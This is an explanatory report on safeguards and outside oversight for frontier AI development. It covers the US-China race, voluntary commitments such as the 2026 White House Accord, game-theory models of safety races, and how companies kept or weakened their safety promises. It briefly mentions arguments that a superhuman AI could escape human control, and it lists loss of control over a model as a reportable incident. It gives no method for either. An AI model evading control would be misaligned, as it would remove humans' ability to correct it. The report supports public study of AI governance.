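# Safeguards and independent oversight for frontier AI development: how to build them and whether they can restrain a race

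## The race and the parts of an accountability system

Oversight of frontier AI means checking from outside how companies build the most capable AI systems, and stopping them when the danger is too great. So far the companies have done most of the checking themselves. In 2026 the heads of several companies publicly asked for outside testing and a slower pace, and in September six companies signed safety promises with the US president. The promises are voluntary, and the six companies are still competing to build stronger systems.

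### What a frontier model is and who builds one

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. This definition is hard to write into a rule because the frontier keeps moving. An early policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), covered any model that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. Some later proposals use criteria that are easier to measure. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework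 for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body set score thresholds on a group of benchmarks and keep updating them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no numerical threshold and extends the term to robots and software agents that run on such models.

Few companies are at the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top of a capability index in October 2026, with Google closer behind than at any time since February. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, also train large models. Chinese developers compete mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

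### In what sense they are racing

Frontier AI development is called a race because each developer gains by being first and fears losing its place to another if it pauses. Hassabis, one of the competitors, describes an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

Leading AI companies face commercial pressure from open models as well as from each other. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion, and that investors now worry cheap substitutes will reduce the leaders' margins. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months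 earlier. A company that stopped improving its models for half a year might therefore end up selling capabilities that its customers could get from a model they can download.

Among countries, the race is mainly between the United States and China. President Trump says it will have a winner and a loser and no "second place", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7% in test scores. These findings are compatible,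 because a few points on a test can take months to gain.

The gap in computing power is much greater. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they expect US export controls to keep Huawei from catching up.

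These numbers bear on the most common objection to oversight in Washington, that any delay helps China. Newsday reported that a June 2026 executive order lets the government vet a model for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. A month's delay would leave most of a seven-month lead intact. It would use up a quarter of the lead if the lead is only four months, the minimum estimate, though the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. An open-ended halt by one country could use up the whole lead.

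### Safeguards and accountability

A safeguard is a limit on a developer's conduct. For example, a developer might promise to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, or to hold back a model that fails. Accountability means that someone else can find out whether the developer kept to the limit and can act if it did not, so a company can have many safeguards but very little accountability.

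Most of what exists today began as voluntary commitments, public promises about safety that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House they would do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* welcomed the promise but argued that red-teaming is worth less when no independent expert validates it. Many developers have since published a safety framework, which lists the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company writes and applies it and can change it.

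An AI company can restrain itself even when no one outside it can hold it accountable. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke the next day of "sometimes not training a model". If the account is right, a safeguard worked. But the public learned of the halt from OpenAI, and would have had little way of knowing if the company had decided to go ahead in a similar case.

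The Accord, the set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed at the White House the day after that halt, includes both safeguards, in its "robust internal controls", and a step toward accountability, in its external auditor. It is only a step because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

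### The ethical case for outside oversight

One argument, based on consent, is that people may take large risks with their own lives but need a better justification for taking them with other people's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing development would be good.

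A poll does not settle a question of consent, and no developer could collect the agreement of everyone on Earth. Societies usually don't demand that everyone exposed to a risk agree to it. People who live near a chemical plant never individually agreed to it, but the arrangement is tolerable because a public process decided how much risk the plant may impose and somebody inspects it. The argument from consent therefore supports a legitimate process more clearly than it supports a ban, at least for risks short of the very worst.

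A second argument is economic. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns of firms that cut corners for profit while the rest of society suffers the harm. Ordinary liability corrects some of this, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If its model helped someone shut down a power grid or start an epidemic, most of the damage would fall on people with no stake in the company, and no court could fully compensate them. The company therefore has less reason than society to prevent such a disaster. But the benefits of AI also reach people outside the company. Hassabis expects faster drug discovery and new clean energy, and patients who wait longer for a treatment are also harmed by a choice they did not make. The economic argument is therefore a reason for someone other than the developer to weigh both the harms and the benefits.

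Who should decide is a question of public authority. Hassabis writes that the economic and moral questions advanced AI will raise "obviously cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for rules that give a voice to civil society and to the people AI affects. Handing the decision to officials is not enough if they decide in private. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) therefore urges the Trump administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that the public can oversee the administration's reviews.

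Government oversight has weaknesses too, because governments are also racing. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. An American agency also answers to American voters, but a serious failure could hurt people in any country.

### Three broad positions

Even people who accept these arguments disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on markets and existing law. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported. A writer in City Journal compares alarm over AI to alarm over railroads in the 1880s and thinks self-regulation is the most promising route to sensible measures. A Hoover Institution paper makes the narrower argument that governments can regulate how people *use* AI but probably not its development, because the knowledge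 is public, computing power is for sale, and no single jurisdiction can decide what capabilities exist. It adds that trying to regulate development may even be counterproductive.

An advantage of this view is that nobody has to predict harms in advance. But existing law mostly applies after harm has occurred, so it is little use against irreversible harm. The Hoover paper's point about computing power also looks weaker at the frontier than elsewhere. If Somala and Bye are right about Huawei, one country's export controls are already limiting what another can build.

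Others would let frontier development continue and add outside oversight. By mid-2026 this was the declared position of the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release but disagreed about what kind of body should make the final decision. Anthropic now says that transparency alone is no longer enough and that government should be able to block dangerous deployments. It is fair to be suspicious when the largest companies ask for rules because, as Axios points out, they already have the lawyers and security teams to comply and a startup does not. That suspicion is a reason to examine who writes the rules and whom they cover, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

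Those who want a halt think oversight of this kind is too weak for the risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, that the first failure could leave no chance to try again, and that countries should therefore agree to stop. If those premises hold, an audit would only document the danger without preventing it. The premises are disputed, and a halt would also delay or forgo the benefits of AI. The greatest practical difficulty is that a halt must bind everyone capable of frontier training, including rivals who distrust each other. A halt goes well beyond the slower pace that the four biggest AI labs endorsed within nine hours on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

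The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how much warning there would be. It is less about the institutions needed than it first appears, because both a halt and liability depend on getting information about companies. A halt would need inspectors to find out who was still training, and a court hearing a claim for damages needs evidence of what a company knew.

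### The parts of a working system

Any scheme that holds developers to a limit needs six parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models and companies the rules apply to | Hassabis would include every model that reaches set benchmark scores and exempt weaker ones from startups and universities. |
| Standard | A written requirement precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a developer has met it | "Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026" is a standard, because anyone can ask for the auditor's name. |
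| Information | What developers must disclose, and to whom | California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks. |
| Check | Who tests whether the information is true | Anthropic would have an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. |
| Authority | What happens when a developer falls short | Anthropic would let the government block a dangerous release and levy fines that rise with repeated violations. |
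| Coordination | How rivals and other countries come to accept the same limits | The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. |

The Accord's phrase "robust internal controls" would not pass as a standard, since two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company had them.

Disclosure duties often center on a critical safety incident, which is an event that the law or proposal requires a developer to report, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it. Outside checks can take several forms. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims or practices. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company, close to that of an employee. An independent verification organization is a private checker that a government licenses to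 certify developers against goals the government sets. Governments also run their own tests, in the United States through CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models (called CAISSI in reports from late 2026).

An oversight body, or watchdog, is an organization outside the developers with a standing duty to check them. Some watchdogs could only publish their findings, and others could block a release. A watchdog could be a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision. FINRA does this for US brokers. Any watchdog can be subject to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

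Coordination may go as far as a pacing agreement, in which rival developers accept a common limit on how fast or how far capabilities advance. Leading figures at rival companies already agree that development should slow, but according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting that into practice is harder.

If one part of an accountability system is missing, the others may not work. An auditor with full access but no standard can describe what a company does but cannot find it in breach. A regulator with the power to block releases will not use it well if nobody has to report incidents. Governments seem to have started with the easier parts. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively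 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment uses public information up to August 2026, so it may miss measures that governments have not made public, and it is not meant to be read as a ranking.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, according to a fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces.
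- **September 2023:** Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, make voluntary commitments of their own.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government.
- **November 2023:** A summit in Britain produces the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, with 28 signatories by MeriTalk's count.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
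- **20 January 2025:** President Trump scraps Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- **September 2025:** California enacts a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.
- **February 2026:** The New Delhi Declaration, from a later summit in the same series, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".
- **May 2026:** Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* records.
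- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order that sets up voluntary government vetting before release.
- **Summer 2026:** Washington twice restricts or delays access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, according to Axios.
- **12 September 2026:** The four biggest AI labs endorse a slower pace of development.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies and Trump sign the Accord.
- **3 December 2026:** The White House announces the first deadlines under the Accord, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.
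- **31 December 2026:** Deadline for each of the six companies to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.

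## Why competition can erode safety promises

A developer can sincerely promise to be careful and still cut corners once a rival threatens to overtake it. This is the main reason to doubt that voluntary commitments will last, and it applies even if no one is reckless or dishonest. The argument depends on several premises, and an oversight system can work by making one of them false.

### The argument and its premises

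In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Safety work takes time.
2. Time decides who wins.
3. Rivals cannot see how careful the others are.
4. Each developer therefore cuts its safety work, expecting the others to do the same.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the competitive pressure to cut back on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by going faster.

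Safety work slows a developer down when it uses researchers and computers that could have made the model more capable, or when it delays the release of a finished model. Some safety work may speed up development as much as any other use of the same money, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to build on. But competition can still erode promises to do safety work that slows a company down, such as delaying a release. If a delay applies equally to every developer, their order doesn't change.

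Being first can decide who wins if the leading company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, or secure scarce chips and researchers. But late entrants can copy the leader's research and see what customers want, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. In frontier AI, open-weight models can catch up within months, so being first doesn't win a market for good, but the leader has to keep improving to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, and they think companies still benefit from speed while the leaders are close together.

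Developers cannot see how careful their rivals are because most safety work happens in private. An auditor or embedded evaluator could show them, but a developer that learns its rival is being careful might use the chance to get ahead. Visibility helps if the developer would rather match a careful rival than beat it, or if rivals can retaliate later against one that cheats.

### The Armstrong model

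In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

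Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions gains little when *μ* is large, because skill usually decides the race, but a team can easily win by taking risks when *μ* is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is short when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them cuts its level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra disaster risk of *ε*. The gain and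 the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety level.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e* (again up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its capability lead over the second team. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to catch up. If the second team is equally capable, Δ is zero and the leader takes no precautions.

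With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate how the factors interact. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety toward speed. Above a critical market size, firms in its model race even though success has a negative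 expected value for them.

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capability, which is a difficult result for advocates of transparency. But the model includes no way to observe a rival's precautions, and teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and adjust their speed over time, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its internal models, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to the real situation, because frontier developers release new models every few months and can change course between releases. They suggest that an embedded evaluator could help by shortening the time before rivals learn of internal progress.

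### A worked example with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. The chance of an accident is 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if the winner was fast. If there is an accident, both developers lose 100, whoever caused it. These numbers are invented, and they leave out harm to everyone else.

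If both are careful, each expects 50 from the prize and loses 5 to accidents, which leaves 45. If both are fast, each loses 20 to accidents, which leaves 30. If one is fast and the other careful, the chance of an accident is 18.5% (90% of 20% plus 10% of 5%), so each expects to lose 18.5. The fast one expects 90 from the prize, which leaves 71.5, and the careful one expects 10, which leaves −8.5.

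| One developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 45 | −8.5 |
| It is fast | 71.5 | 30 |

Each developer does better by going fast, by 26.5 if its rival is careful and by 38.5 if its rival is fast. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each, although they would each get 45 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Public promises to be careful do not alone change these payoffs, so each developer still gains by breaking its promise.

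How much a penalty changes the payoffs depends on its expected value, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator detects the violation. Once the expected penalty exceeds 26.5, a developer with a careful rival does better by being careful too, so both can stay careful. But if each expects the other to go fast, both will still go fast until the expected penalty exceeds 38.5. Beyond that, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

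The necessary fine rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Chance of detection | Fine above which mutual care can hold | Fine above which care is always best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.5 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 53 | 77 |
| 25% | 106 | 154 |
| 10% | 265 | 385 |

If the chance of detection is 25%, the fine must be larger than the prize. If the regulator can collect at most 100, it must catch more than 26.5% of violations for mutual care to hold, and more than 38.5% to make care the best choice in every case. Below these rates, only better inspection helps, because the regulator couldn't collect a larger fine.

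Wrongly fining careful developers also weakens the deterrent. If the regulator fines half of fast developers and a tenth of careful ones, going fast raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, and the minimum fine needed for mutual care rises from 53 to about 66.

### When assurance is enough

An expected penalty between 26.5 and 38.5 turns the example from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If the expected penalty is 30, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will be. If the penalty is 35, being 30% sure is enough. A promise can make a difference in this game if the rival has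 grounds to believe it.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the payoff table:

- Mutual care is worth more (the 45).
- A careful developer loses less if its rival goes fast (the −8.5).
- A fast developer gains less from a careful rival (the 71.5).
- Mutual haste is worse for both (the 30).

The fifth is trust, or how confident each developer is that the other will cooperate. The paper also points out that repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, because a developer that cheats today faces retaliation tomorrow. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

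Some writers think the race is already an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do, so no penalty is needed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence make cooperation strategically sound for each state racing to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a bleaker argument, that players may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is.

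The two-developer example shows how each could be partly right, since fear of disaster can keep two careful developers careful but does very little to stop two that are already racing. If each developer lost more than 296 in an accident, instead of 100, a developer with a careful rival would do best to be careful too. With a fast rival, the loss would have to exceed 2,667 for care to be the best choice. This threshold is so high because the fast rival will probably win anyway, so one developer's care lowers the chance of an accident only from 20% to 18.5%.

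Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division. In their model, mutual racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and a very high risk rules out permanent racing. Both racing and restraint are stable when the risk lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, making restraint easier. Stronger rivalry (a larger *β*) widens the middle range, where the outcome depends on trust.

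The leaders' statements don't show whether their companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Players in either game would say this, because in both they prefer mutual care to mutual haste. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company stays careful when it knows that its rival is careful and that it could get ahead by rushing.

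Even in an assurance game, it can be hard for firms to assure each other that they will stop. *Racing to Ruin* also examines the case where each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect its rival to follow promptly.

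### Objections to the argument

Customers' demand for reliability could counter competitive pressure by letting careful companies earn more. In the example, for both developers to stay careful, a careful winner's prize would have to be worth 53 more than a fast winner's. For a developer to choose care against a fast rival, the premium would have to exceed 385, because a careful developer would seldom win it. Customers also have to be able to recognize reliability. They can tell whether a coding tool works, but Askell and colleagues doubt that most can judge how likely a complex AI system is to cause harm. And buyers have little reason to pay extra to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

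In the Armstrong model, a developer with a large enough lead does best by choosing complete safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic are level at the top, so neither has that kind of lead. If one company were far ahead, it would have more room to be careful, but everyone would then depend on its judgment.

Liability already gives companies a reason to be careful, and it probably works well for ordinary harms. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure together keep drug companies' safety standards at an acceptable level, preventing a race to the bottom. This is good evidence that competition need not destroy safety, but weaker evidence about disasters. In the example, mutual care holds only if the winner owes outsiders at least 171 after an accident, and care is best in every case only if the winner owes more than 405. A winner that gained a prize of 100 and lost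 100 in the accident may be unable to pay.

There is also a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after their opponent had done so, as expected from the race argument. Being ahead seemed to make them more cautious, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

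The experiment gives less support to the idea that a bigger penalty will produce more care. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted it would. They found the effect of opponents' moves only in exploratory analysis, after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were not companies with lawyers and boards. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that real developers would respond to penalties as neatly as the two in the example.

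### When a common rule helps

A rule against haste can also do harm, if haste is worth the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. When the prize is close and large, they find three zones:

- **Compliance zone**, where *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The danger is great enough that developers choose safety by themselves, and regulation changes little.
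- **Dilemma zone**, where *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads. Regulation helps here.
- **Innovation zone**, where *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. Moving fast is better for the developers as a group, and regulation holds back useful progress.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the dilemma zone covers risks from 33% to 78%. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears. When the prize is far off, Han and colleagues find that developers can be too cautious, in which case lighter monitoring would raise welfare. But welfare in the model is the racers' average payoff. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would want to step in at risks well below 33%.

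Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on research. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race that fast. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs will race like this.

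The model is useful for comparing remedies. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common limit on research. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on research would reduce it to 4.1%.

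## What developers have done with their promises

AI companies have dropped and weakened safety promises since 2023. It is harder to show whether they did so because of competition, since outsiders usually see only the new wording and the company's own explanation. Many early promises were also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

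The companies that signed the White House commitments promised eight things, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did them. They said they would arrange internal and external red-teaming, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also said they would label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

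Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well companies had kept their commitments up to the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies (the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024). A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

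| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the company scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on protecting weights, and each met two of the three indicators.

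A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about security, because describing how they watch for insider threats helps insiders avoid detection. But for each security indicator, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more.

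Companies have less excuse for saying nothing about rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for labeling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was vague, asking companies to "commit generally" to protecting children, among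 other things.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check that relied on the companies' own answers. After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The check found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

These scores are weak evidence about the effects of competition. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the closest rivals in the race, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. A simple version of the race argument implies the opposite. But the commitments suit large model developers best, and some of the other ten build few or no models. The study has no scores from before the promises, so it cannot show whether signing changed any company's behavior.

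### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

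The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. Meta did publish its first framework that month, though, and xAI had a draft.

The evaluation group METR keeps track of the frameworks. METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, two of them from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories. Together with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also names companies that had published nothing, the count gives this picture of the original group:

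| What the company had published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same 12 companies. So the companies that missed the deadline had not caught up, and the commitments had no legal force or penalties to make them do so.

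Some published frameworks left out the hardest part of the promise, the conditions for halting development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had both, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that count, 10 of the 16 original signatories had not published both by December 2025.

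The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, but it allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. A company can therefore follow the procedure while abandoning the substance of its commitments.

### What the safety indexes found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading companies twice a year. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, hopes that public comparison will offset competitive pressure. Independent experts assign the grades using public material and companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered the survey. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, blames poor grades on a lack of regulation.

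In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), three companies got a C+ for their safety frameworks, the highest grade in that category, and two failed. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. Grades for sharing information ranged from A- to D-.

The next edition covered nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, out of 4.3, and adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These are four of the six companies that had conditions for both kinds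 of halt in December.

An index is better for comparing companies than for checking whether each kept its promises, because it also grades practices that a company never promised, and a company can move up because others got worse. None of the editions repeats the 30 White House indicators, so they do not update Wang and colleagues' scores. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both were competing with the same leaders, so competitive pressure alone cannot explain why one rose and the other fell.

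### How to judge whether competition was the cause

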